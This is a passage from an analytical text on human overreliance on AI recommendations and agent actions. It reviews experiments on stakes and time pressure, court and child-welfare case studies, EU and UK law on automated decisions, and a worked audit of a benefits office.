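Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account on 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. For some participants it also highlighted the path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

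Without the highlighted path, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. The path made no measurable difference in the small and medium mazes but reduced overreliance in the large ones, where it saved the most work. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help, probably because following them was almost as tiring as solving the maze. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion.

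The test of stakes involved 114 people and large mazes. Each right answer earned one cent in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger, as the account predicts.

As a rough estimate, suppose a participant thought the AI was wrong one time in five and that a check would catch nine mistakes in ten. With the larger bonus, checking would earn them an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × 50 cents, or 9 cents. At the study's base pay of $4 for 20 minutes, that is what they earned in 27 seconds. With the smaller bonus, checking would earn them only about half a second's pay.

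Even so, the highlighted path, which made mistakes easier to see, had more than twice the effect of multiplying the reward by fifty (2.47 against 0.93 on the scale of the researchers' statistical models). But the path was an unusually good explanation, since it always exposed the mistake. The mazes were also harmless, and some participants enjoyed them. Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that people may behave differently when a wrong decision has serious consequences.

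### When higher stakes do not improve checking

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, found almost the opposite. Participants examined pictures of imaginary creatures built from eight blocks and decided whether each one had an invented bone disease. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two of the listed symptoms. Participants first judged 40 pictures alone, then judged the same pictures again in a different order with an AI's recommendations, 12 of which were wrong. Johnson recruited 60 people and analysed the results of 52, in two groups:

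| | Low stakes (24 people) | Raised stakes (28 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The disease | Mild, with low-risk treatment | Life-threatening, with invasive treatment and a warning on the screen |
| Promised bonus | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| Accuracy needed for the full bonus | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy at the bottom of the bonus scale | 60% | 75% |

Everyone received £4.50 in the end, whatever their accuracy.

With the AI's help, the raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis, by an average of 0.44 standard deviations (d = 0.44). A randomly chosen person from that group would be slower than one from the other group about 62% of the time. The raised-stakes group also accepted more of the wrong recommendations (r = 0.27, conventionally a small to medium effect). The groups did not differ measurably in overall accuracy or in how much they trusted the AI.

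Both differences are statistically weak. The difference in overreliance only just reached the usual threshold for significance. Johnson reports that the difference in time also reached it, but an effect of that size in groups of 24 and 28 would normally give a p-value of about 0.12, which is not significant.

It is also unclear what the experiment changed. Both groups gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5, so the low-stakes group may already have felt that a lot was at stake. The raised-stakes group also had a harder target. Someone who followed every recommendation would have been right 70% of the time and, if the bonus shrank steadily to nothing, would have earned £1 in the low-stakes group and nothing in the raised-stakes group. The raised-stakes group therefore had more reason to question the AI, which makes its extra overreliance harder to explain as a sensible response to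 the rewards.

Johnson also looked at cases where a participant's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep their answer, with the odds multiplied by about 3.1 for each extra standard deviation of time. In the raised-stakes group, that multiplier was 0.32 times as large, or about 1, which means that extra time made no clear difference. This doesn't support Johnson's description of these people as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they took.

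Haduong and Smith tested the effect of stakes in a hotel-review experiment with 302 participants. People earned 50 cents for a right answer, and in one condition they also lost 80 cents for a wrong one. This penalty raised the difference between a right and a wrong answer from 50 cents to $1.30.

Haduong and Smith report that the penalty made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice. But they also give an average of about 30 seconds for both conditions, which is hard to reconcile with those increases. Accuracy hardly changed. It rose slightly with no explanation and fell slightly with one written by a language model, and in both cases people became worse at resisting wrong advice. When the AI highlighted words in the review, the penalty made people more willing to accept right advice and didn't change their resistance to wrong advice.

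People could check answers more easily in the mazes than in the other two tasks. If a suggested path hit a wall, the participant knew it was wrong. People judging hotel reviews on their own are right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, so thinking harder helps them little. Johnson suggests that the creatures were complicated enough to leave people unsure of their own judgement. Higher stakes may therefore improve scrutiny only when people have a good way to find the mistake. This explanation fits all three experiments, but none of them tested it by varying the stakes and the ease of checking independently.

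### Why extra effort can be wasted

Higher stakes may make people repeat the check they already know when they need a different one. A clerk who learns that the deletion is critical may read all 1,200 purchase dates a second time. The clerk will find nothing wrong, because the dates are correct and the missing warranty claims are in another database.

People may also use the extra time to worry about being blamed. Suppose a clerk is 55% sure that a customer's record should stay in the database, but the system recommends deleting it. The clerk expects 10 points of blame for a mistake made alone but only 4 for a mistake made by following the system. The expected blame is 0.45 × 10, or 4.5 points, for keeping the record and 0.55 × 4, or 2.2 points, for deleting it, so a clerk who only wants to avoid blame would delete it. If the clerk also dislikes going against their own judgement, by the equivalent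 of 5 points, the total for deleting the record rises to 7.2 and keeping it is the better choice.

Now suppose the blame for a mistake becomes ten times as great. Keeping the customer then carries a penalty of 45 points and deleting the customer carries a penalty of 27, so the clerk follows the system despite thinking it is probably wrong. The numbers are invented, but higher stakes could increase overreliance in this way even in someone who thinks carefully. Johnson mentions a spreading of responsibility as one possible reason for the result. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* similarly warns that a decision aid may weaken its user's sense of responsibility. If that happens, raising the stakes for the company may not raise them much for the clerk.

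What people are accountable for may matter. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students with an automated aid made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a flight simulator. Perhaps most professionals already feel responsible, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots are more likely to say they feel accountable.

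Accountability could even make people use AI advice less appropriately. Haduong and Smith cite a survey of managers in which the pressure of responsibility had this effect, although the survey asked managers how they would behave and did not observe them.

Higher stakes can also make people less willing to use an AI system at all. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) described several situations to participants and found that the more serious the possible consequences, the more often people avoided an algorithm. But the situations also differed in other ways. A follow-up, *When it really matters* (2024), acknowledges that people may simply dislike self-driving cars or dating platforms. It compares two situations that differ only in how severe the consequences could be. Its subtitle reports that algorithm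 aversion is most common when it is most harmful.

This does not contradict Johnson's result, because the two kinds of study are about different decisions. Someone may prefer a human doctor to an algorithm for a serious illness, yet still give in to the algorithm's recommendation once it is on the screen. Avoiding an algorithm is also different from checking it, because a person who refuses to use one rejects its right answers along with its mistakes. This can be harmful when the algorithm is more accurate than people.

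### What haste does

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying logical rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%. The researchers counted an answer as overreliance when it matched the AI's and was not the best one.

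In one experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for aliens, some with a timer set to a recommended maximum of 60 seconds per alien. Those with the timer could take longer, but it changed colour and then counted into negative numbers. Choosing an inferior medicine earned half marks.

| Help from the AI | Time per alien, without and with the timer | Score, without and with the timer | Overreliance, without and with the timer |
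|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 and 44 seconds | 66% and 51% | Does not apply |
| Recommendation shown at once | 76 and 41 seconds | 77% and 74% | 41% and 59% |
| Recommendation shown after a first answer | 79 and 55 seconds | 79% and 76% | 36% and 44% |

The timer raised overreliance by 18 percentage points when people saw the recommendation at once and by eight points when they answered first, though the researchers describe the smaller increase as marginal. Answering first therefore seems to give some protection against haste, but it took 14 seconds longer per alien under the timer.

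People with the AI's help still scored far better under the timer than people without it. Following a recommendation quickly is often sensible when most are good. But a company that looked only at the average score might not notice the extra overreliance, which would matter much more if one of the wrong medicines could kill the patient.

An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, in which 159 people alternated between five-minute periods with and without the timer, gave a weaker result. Among those who saw the recommendation immediately, overreliance was 56% with the timer and 51% without, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had worked under the timer also stayed fast after it disappeared, which would have made the two conditions more alike. If reviewers behave similarly at work, those who rush in the morning could also check less carefully in the afternoon, even when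 they have more time.

Some people were consistently more likely than others to overrely on the AI. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under the timer, the half of participants who overrelied most scored about 55% when they saw the recommendation immediately and 70% when they answered first. The other half scored about the same either way. A company could therefore test reviewers with known mistakes and ask only those who tend to overrely to answer first.

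Haduong and Smith also set a time limit, paying the bonus only if people answered correctly within 30 seconds. People took about that long without a limit, but with it they averaged 20 seconds. Some of the haste was therefore unnecessary, and the researchers attribute it to anxiety.

The time limit slightly reduced accuracy. When people saw explanations, the limit made them less likely to switch to right advice and less likely to resist wrong advice. This looks more like a decline in their ability to tell right advice from wrong than a general readiness to agree, because people who were just following the AI more would also have accepted more right advice. Haduong and Smith conclude instead that people under time pressure relied more on the AI, and one participant did say they had simply gone with its decision on the timed reviews.

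### Specialists against the clock

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people who work in pathology, almost all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The participants first made the estimates alone, then looked at the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate. For half of the images in each round, they had a ten-second timer, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds.

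The average weight on the AI's advice was 0.49 without the timer and 0.55 with it. This increase was statistically significant, but the measure differs from the usual weight on advice:

weight = distance from first estimate to final estimate ÷ (distance from first estimate to final estimate + distance from final estimate to advice)

The formula gives a positive weight even when a pathologist moves away from the AI's estimate. For example, if the pathologist's first estimate is 40%, the AI's is 60%, and the pathologist's second is 30%, the weight is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. People's estimates can also change over two weeks for reasons unrelated to the AI. If a ten-second limit makes estimates less consistent, it could raise the measured weight even if nobody relies more on the advice.

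The study also found that specialists gave more weight to the AI when its estimate was close to their own wrong one. This link was slightly weaker with a timer (0.56) than without one (0.65). Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry follow the AI more generally, whether or not it agrees with them. This is plausible, but the difference was small, and the weight specialists gave the AI does not measure whether they examined the image.

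People also turn to automation more often when they are short of time and using it is optional. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, participants matched missiles to missions and could ask a computer for a plan. In one of two five-minute exercises, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again.

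Time pressure roughly doubled the odds of using the automatic planner more often among the 16 participants analysed (95% range 1.16 to 3.42 times), while performance did not change significantly. The planner always produced plans that obeyed the strict rules, so using it was a reasonable way to save time. The best performer under time pressure let the planner produce a plan and then improved it by hand. Others said afterwards that they should have used the planner but had felt too rushed to think of it, so haste can also stop people from using help they need.

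### The answer that is easiest to give

Time pressure does not always make people follow an AI more. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and others in which people answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation. Giving people less time for their first answer did not consistently increase their reliance on the AI, and giving them less time to reconsider after seeing the recommendation usually reduced it.

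One explanation is that people in a hurry choose whichever answer is already available, which may be the AI's recommendation if they see it first or their own answer if they have already written one. This would explain why time pressure raised overreliance more in Swaroop's experiment when people saw the recommendation immediately. It would also mean that people under pressure may answer independently of the AI without having checked its recommendation or their own answer carefully.

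The idea matters for AI systems that act because the easiest response then depends on what happens if the person does nothing. Nearly all the experiments on stakes and time pressure described here tested advice, and none also varied whether the AI advised or acted. Olson and Sarter's pilots missed more conflicts under time pressure when the automation needed their consent, but that study had no advisory system for comparison. The effects of stakes and time pressure on how people review actions are therefore mostly inferred.

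Take the clerk from the earlier calculation about silence, who checks half of all proposals and accepts 40% of the wrong ones after checking. Suppose haste cuts the share checked to a quarter. If the quality of each check stays the same, these are the shares of wrong proposals that take effect:

| What happens to unread proposals | Clerk checks half | Clerk checks a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| They wait | 20% | 10% |
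| The clerk approves 90% of them unread | 65% | 78% |
| They run unless the clerk stops them | 70% | 85% |

When unread proposals wait, haste reduces the share of wrong proposals that take effect, because fewer proposals of any kind go through. But unfinished work piles up, including many proposals that are right. The clerk then has a reason to start approving proposals without reading them, which moves the company from the first row to the second. A deadline can therefore weaken approval even if the procedure stays the same.

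### Reversible actions and the pace of work

Stakes also mean something slightly different once an AI system acts. A wrong recommendation does no harm until somebody follows it. A wrong action does harm at once, although people may be able to reverse it. If s is the chance that someone notices the mistake in time to undo it, then

expected loss = s × cost of undoing it + (1 − s) × cost if nobody undoes it

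In the records example, restoring the sixty customers costs $7,200. Suppose that losing their records permanently would cost $60,000 and that the company keeps a backup for thirty days. If there is a 90% chance that someone notices the mistake within that time, the expected loss is $12,480. Keeping the backup long enough to raise that chance to 99% would reduce the expected loss to $7,728. Being able to reverse an action only helps if people are likely to discover the mistake while they can still undo it.

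An undo button may also reduce scrutiny before an action, because a reviewer who expects to be able to reverse a mistake sees less at stake. That is reasonable if somebody checks the result later, but dangerous if nobody has that job. The danger is greater when the action is only partly reversible. For example, a company can restore a deleted customer record from a backup, but it cannot take back an email telling the customer that their account no longer exists.

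Systems that act can also set the pace at which people work. A recommendation can stay on the screen until the clerk returns from lunch. An agent that needs approval will wait too, but it makes no progress meanwhile, so a three-minute check takes up the clerk's time and may also delay the agent's work by three minutes. On the effort-and-benefit account, this delay makes checking less worthwhile even if the clerk has no deadline.

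If the system acts unless someone stops it, its designer decides how long a reviewer has to check each proposal. A reviewer with ten seconds to veto an action cannot finish a check that takes a minute, even if the stakes are high and the reviewer is willing to do it.

An agent can also produce proposals faster than people can review them. If one arrives every 30 seconds and a proper check takes three minutes, the company needs six reviewers working without a break to keep up. With one reviewer, five out of six proposals must wait or go ahead without a proper check. The company can slow the agent down, give it fewer actions that need review, or decide openly which proposals nobody will check. If it does none of these, the reviewer will probably have to decide under time pressure which proposals to leave unchecked.

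### A time budget for 240 proposals

Suppose one reviewer has two hours in which an agent will make 240 proposals. That leaves an average of 30 seconds for each. If a real check takes three minutes, because the reviewer has to open the support database and look up the customers, the reviewer can check only 40.

The reviewer can glance at every proposal or check a few properly. Which is better depends on how many more mistakes a longer check catches. Suppose 2% of the proposals are wrong, a 30-second look catches 5% of the mistakes, and a three-minute check catches 60%. Suppose also that 25 of the 240 actions are irreversible and no more likely than the others to be wrong.

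| How the reviewer spends two hours | Expected mistakes caught | Expected irreversible mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds on each of the 240 proposals | 0.24 of 4.8 | 0.025 of 0.5 |
| Three minutes on each of 40 proposals chosen at random | 0.48 of 4.8 | 0.05 of 0.5 |
| Three minutes on each of the 25 irreversible ones and 15 others chosen at random | 0.48 of 4.8 | 0.30 of 0.5 |

With no extra effort, a reviewer who checks the irreversible actions first catches twelve times as many irreversible mistakes as one who glances at everything. The gain comes from spending enough time on a proposal to find a mistake, and from choosing the proposals where a mistake would do the most lasting damage.

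Quick looks would catch more mistakes overall than full checks if their detection rate were above 10%, because the reviewer can take six quick looks in the time one full check takes. This could easily happen with mistakes visible in the proposal, such as a command that names the wrong database. The company should therefore seed proposals with errors to measure how many reviewers catch at each speed. It should also automate checks for anything a person could spot at a glance, and save the reviewer's three minutes for evidence outside the proposal.

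The 15 random checks help estimate the error rate among the 215 reversible proposals. They give little protection during those two hours, because if 2% of the proposals are wrong, a random sample of 15 has only about a 26% chance of including a mistake. But over 20 such sessions the reviewer will have checked 300 proposals that everyone assumed were low-risk. If the reviewer finds no mistakes among them, the true error rate is probably below 1%, or below about 1.7% if the checks catch only 60% of mistakes.

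The reviewer should choose the sample with a random number generator. Reviewers who pick for themselves are likely to choose proposals that look strange or are quick to read, and would learn little about the rest. Random checks can also reveal actions the company has wrongly classed as reversible. For example, an agent may propose deleting a "temporary" file that is the only backup.

Before the session starts, the company needs to decide which actions count as irreversible, because a reviewer under time pressure may be tempted to classify difficult cases as reversible. It could base the rule on what an action does, and treat every payment, every message to someone outside the company and every deletion without a tested backup as irreversible. The agent's own description is not enough, since an agent that has misunderstood an action may also misjudge whether anyone can reverse it.

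If there are 60 irreversible proposals, checking them all takes the reviewer three hours, so the agent should hold the last 20 until someone has time. The reversible proposals outside the sample can go ahead as long as the log marks them as unread. If the reviewer had to click "yes" for each of them, the log would show 240 approvals, and nobody could tell which 40 the reviewer had checked.

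## Telling whether an adviser has become the decision-maker

A log of approvals that all look alike is just as uninformative when an AI system only gives advice. The person who formally makes the decision may just sign what the system recommends, so that in practice the system decides. Someone who loses a benefit this way may wrongly think an official weighed their case.

### How advice turns into a decision

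One sign is that staff nearly always follow the recommendations, but they might have reached the same answers alone. It is more useful to compare what happens with and without the recommendation:

pull of the recommendation = share of cases that end as the system recommends when staff see the recommendation − share that end that way when they don't

Suppose officers stop 97% of the benefit claims that a system recommends stopping. If they would have stopped 96% of the same claims without the system, its recommendations raise the rate by only one percentage point, and the officers are still deciding. If they would have stopped 60%, its recommendations determine the outcome in more than a third of the cases.

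Office procedure can create this pull even if nobody intends it, such as when staff have to justify refusing a recommendation but not agreeing with it. Suppose an officer has an hour for 20 cases. Agreeing takes one minute, but refusing takes 12 because the officer has to write a reason and find a manager to approve it. The officer has time for only three refusals, so at least 85% of the recommendations will go through, even if half are wrong.

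Staff may also lack the time or standing to disagree. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025). According to a commentary in FedScoop, which covers US government technology, a reviewer can satisfy a rule requiring a "human in the loop" without the information, expertise or institutional support to challenge the system.

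### A judge who saw the score in half the cases

To measure properly how much a recommendation influences a decision, researchers have to withhold it in some cases at random. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) did this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which studied a criminal court in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, the judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to demand a cash deposit (cash bail). A risk assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the chance that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

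The computer produced a recommendation in all 1,891 cases, but the judge saw it in only about half of them. These figures come from the trial's interim data:

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Imposed cash bail when the system recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Released without cash bail when the system recommended that | 85% | 89% |
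| Imposed cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The recommendations therefore raised agreement by about 5.6 points, with a 95% range of roughly 2 to 10. Most of the agreement would have happened without them. The recommendations hardly changed how many people had to pay, but they somewhat changed which people had to.

Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that the judge rejected the AI's recommendations in 30% of cases. In the interim data, that figure matches how often the judge's decisions differed from recommendations the judge never saw. When the judge did see the recommendations, the decisions differed from them in about 24% of cases. An office that counts disagreements needs to separate cases in which staff saw the advice from cases in which they didn't, because staff cannot reject advice they haven't seen.

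It is harder to tell whether the recommendations made the judge more accurate. The trial counts a decision as wrong if the judge released someone who then misbehaved, or imposed cash bail on someone who would have behaved if released without it. Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake directly. But the number of people who would have behaved but had to pay equals everyone who would have behaved, minus those the judge released who did behave. Because the researchers assigned cases at random, the share who would have behaved should be about the same in both groups, so it cancels out:

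change in error rate = (share released who misbehaved − share released who behaved, with recommendations) − (the same difference without them)

For example, imagine 1,000 cases in each group. With recommendations, the judge releases 750 people, of whom 150 misbehave and 600 behave. Without them, the judge releases 740, of whom 148 misbehave and 592 behave. Subtracting the number who behave from the number who misbehave gives −450 with recommendations and −444 without, so the recommendations prevent six wrong decisions per 1,000 cases. A benefits office could use the same method, since it also never learns what would have happened to the people it turned down.

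In the real trial, the recommendations did not measurably change the judge's error rate. Because the judge made every decision, Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for how the score would have performed alone. But they conclude that it would have made more mistakes than the judge in predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it would have led to cash bail for people who would have done neither. The judge therefore had good reason to keep disagreeing with its recommendations.

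The trial involved only one judge, who may have been unusually independent. It also evaluated decisions only by what people would have done if released, and a judge may have other legitimate concerns. Still, it shows that an official can see a recommendation in hundreds of cases and continue to make the decisions.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

The trial did not plant any errors in the scores, but a software fault caused errors in the scores used at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the hotline afterwards. Staff there decide whether a report of possible neglect or abuse needs an investigation. From August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report. If a child's score for risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the system flagged the case, and staff needed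 a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

For some families, the fault made the system read parts of their history as zero, so the score it displayed was wrong, though usually not by much. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and what staff had done.

Staff did not rely on the displayed score alone. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. They seem to have been right to do so, since more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

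The results for flagged cases are less clear. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those that the system had flagged by mistake. The lower rate may mean that staff could spot some of the mistakes even when they needed approval to refuse, but it could also be due to chance. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later analysis of the same hotline, reports only 41 wrongly flagged cases, so the 57% rate has a 95% range of about 42% to 71%, which includes 66%.

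The later analysis also controls for the type of allegation, the month and the member of staff. In it, a wrong flag multiplied the odds of an investigation by an estimated 2.4, though the p-value of 0.02 missed the study's strict threshold of 0.01. The investigations that followed wrong flags also seemed to lead to services less often than comparable ones. So the same staff who corrected scores that were too low may have gone along with wrong flags. The need for approval may have discouraged them from refusing, but a flag also signals serious danger, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

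The system also affected families whose cases a correct score would not have flagged. The county could investigate only a limited number of cases, and after it introduced the tool, the share of these cases it investigated fell from 61% to 49%. A manager who checked only whether staff agreed with the flags would miss this effect.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point to several things that probably helped staff. Staff could still hear the allegation, and they had the access and time to check the county's records, which showed the correct history even when the score did not reflect it. Many had also learned the job before the tool arrived, so they knew how to read the raw records. The researchers could not vary these conditions, so the study can't show which mattered or whether people hired later would do as well.

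Staff also seem to have corrected individual cases without discovering the underlying fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have found it if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, although they might also have trusted that summary and stopped opening the records. An office needs someone to look for patterns in the refusals, because each officer sees only a few.

### Following advice about some people more than others

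Staff who reject a reasonable share of recommendations may still be stricter with some groups. In experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of the prediction's source.

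Dutch civil servants did not show this selective pattern in a further experiment. It took place shortly after a national scandal in which the authorities, using a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefits fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The evidence for selective following therefore comes from the public, and officials may behave differently when there has been no recent scandal.

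At the Allegheny hotline, Fogliato and colleagues found no measurable difference by race in how staff responded to the tool. Staff investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports. If the tool alone had chosen the same number of cases, the figures would have been 66% and 51%. With staff deciding, the gap was nine points rather than 15, the same as before the tool was introduced. An office can check whether staff follow a system more readily for one group than another by comparing how often they reject its proposals for each group, as long as it also compares how often the system was wrong about each group.

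### What the law asks

Several laws depend on whether a person or a system made the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions, such as explicit consent or a law that permits the decision, require safeguards. In some cases the person can demand a human review and contest the decision.

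The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to put a person at the end of the process. If that person signs off on the system's proposals without checking them, the applicant gets neither a real review nor the protection meant for automated decisions.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed wanted to know how it had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused loans in almost all cases when the applicant's score was too low.

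The judgment gives no percentage at which a lender counts as drawing strongly on a score. A high refusal rate is evidence that a lender does so, but as the Wisconsin trial showed, some of the agreement between decisions and recommendations may have nothing to do with the recommendations. The case also concerned a score that one organisation passed to another. Where an office runs its own system, the issue is whether its staff take a real part in the final decision.

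Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. But awareness may not be enough, since Skitka's students still followed many wrong instructions after training that explained automation bias.

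The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as hiring and public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning the automated assessment of a person's characteristics. The test addresses officials who only sign, but it leaves open how to show that involvement was meaningful.

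Other rules mainly concern formal authority, which an official can have and never use. An article from the European Corporate Governance Institute cites a Canadian directive that requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases, and Washington State's facial recognition law, which requires a reviewer with "the authority to alter the decision under review."

None of these rules sets a detection rate, but measurements could help to answer the questions they raise:

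| Rule | Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and SCHUFA | How much does the outcome depend on the score? | Outcomes with and without the score |
| AI Act Article 14 | Can overseers understand and override the output? | Detection rate, access to records, time |
| UK test | Is the human involvement meaningful? | How often staff change wrong proposals |
| Washington State law | Can the reviewer alter the decision? | What happens to refusals |

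### Can required oversight make things worse?

Green (2022) argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 40 such policies in an earlier draft of the article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), and concluded that people are unable to perform the oversight the policies require. If so, a promise of oversight gives the public a false sense of security and makes a flawed system easier to adopt. It also lets the agency and the supplier avoid responsibility when the system does harm, because they can blame the official who was supposed to oversee it.

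Green would put the duty on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports any proposed human oversight. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by researchers in psychology, law and computer science, describes an imaginary hospital system that gets 90% of diagnoses right, overseen by doctors who get 80% right. If each diagnosis has two possible answers and the errors are unrelated, the doctor and the system will disagree in 26 of every 100 cases. The system will be right in 18 of those and the doctor in 8, so a doctor who always insists on their own answer will be wrong in more than two-thirds of disagreements. Oversight improves accuracy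 only if doctors can tell in which disagreements the system is wrong.

The article also cites growing evidence that people feel more comfortable with an AI system when a human is involved, as the German bank's customers seem to have felt. Human oversight can therefore make people trust a system more even when it doesn't make the system better.

In-Mind recommends that organisations first decide what the overseer is for, such as catching errors or giving people someone to appeal to, and then design the system, training and working conditions for that purpose. It also recommends treating the overseer as one safeguard among several, and cites the Allegheny study as a promising example of human oversight reducing risk.

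That study is good evidence against the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but weaker evidence against Green's complaint about policy. The county learned how well its staff had corrected the scores only because a fault occurred and researchers later had access to the records. Most offices would have to test their oversight deliberately, and a rule that only requires a human reviewer gives them no reason to do so.

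Both positions depend on testing, and they differ mainly on what an agency should do before it has evidence. Green would have the agency wait, while someone who expects oversight to improve with practice might let it start using the system and learn from experience. Testing first seems better for a system that can cut off a family's income. An agency can run a trial in which staff see the recommendations but payments continue until someone has checked the result.

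### An audit of one benefits office

Suppose a city office pays housing support and uses an AI system to recommend which claims to stop. In three months, the system recommends stopping 3,000 claims, and the office stops 2,910 of them, a follow rate of 97%. The manager says officers make every decision.

The audit first calculates separate follow rates for right and wrong recommendations. Two experienced assessors from another city take a random sample of 300 recommendations and judge each claim from the full file, without seeing the recommendation or the outcome. The office also chooses another 300 claims at random, hides the recommendations from its own officers, and mixes the files with others so that nobody can guess what the system proposed. The assessors judge these claims too. Their judgments show that 270 recommendations in each sample were right and 30 were wrong.

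| Claims stopped | Officers saw the recommendation | Officers did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | 267 of 270 (99%) | 257 of 270 (95%) |
| Recommendation wrong | 24 of 30 (80%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All | 291 of 300 (97%) | 266 of 300 (89%) |

The system's overall pull is only about eight points, but its pull on wrong recommendations is 50 (95% range 25 to 67). Officers would mostly have agreed with its correct recommendations anyway, but they usually follow its wrong ones too. Over the three months, its advice leads the office to stop about 100 more claims correctly and about 150 more wrongly. In total, about 240 households wrongly lose their support, including those that officers would have wrongly cut off without the advice.

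To help find out why, the auditor then plants 40 errors among the real recommendations and makes sure that no payment stops because of them. Half are visible on the recommendation screen, such as a rent figure from the wrong year. For the other 20, the evidence is a letter in the tenant's document folder. Officers catch 14 of the visible errors and two of the others. They can recognise a mistake when they see it, but they seldom open the folder.

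The next step is to compare the time officers have with the time they need. The office allows 250 hours for the 3,000 reviews, or five minutes each, and reading a folder properly takes 20. Even if officers spent all 250 hours on full checks, they could complete only 750, and telling them to be more careful would not change this.

The auditor also looks at the reasons on file. Officers can agree with one click but have to write a paragraph to refuse. For the audit, the software picks one agreement in ten at random, after the click, and prompts the officer to say what evidence they used. At a minute each, this takes about five hours over the three months. Of the 291 answers, 240 repeat the system's reason. Some officers may have checked more than they wrote down, so the auditor compares their answers with the log of who opened which folder. If the office finds that requiring a written reason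 for every agreement is too much work, it should also make refusals quicker to record.

Finally, the auditor checks what happens when officers refuse a recommendation. Officers tried to refuse 150, but each refusal needed a team leader's approval, and the leaders turned down 60. The assessors read those 60 files and find that the officer was right in 40. The sample implies that about 300 of the 3,000 recommendations were wrong. Officers tried to refuse about 100 of these (33%), but leaders approved only about 60 of those refusals (20% of the wrong recommendations). The approval rule therefore accounts for about 13 of the 50 points of pull on wrong recommendations.

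Officers' annual appraisals also include a "consistency score", which falls whenever they depart from the system. An officer who refuses often may be careless or may be the best reviewer in the office, but either would get a low score. The auditor should compare each officer's refusals with the assessors' judgements before anyone uses those refusals in an appraisal. It also helps to ask officers privately whether they have stopped refusing, because the log only shows refusals they actually made.

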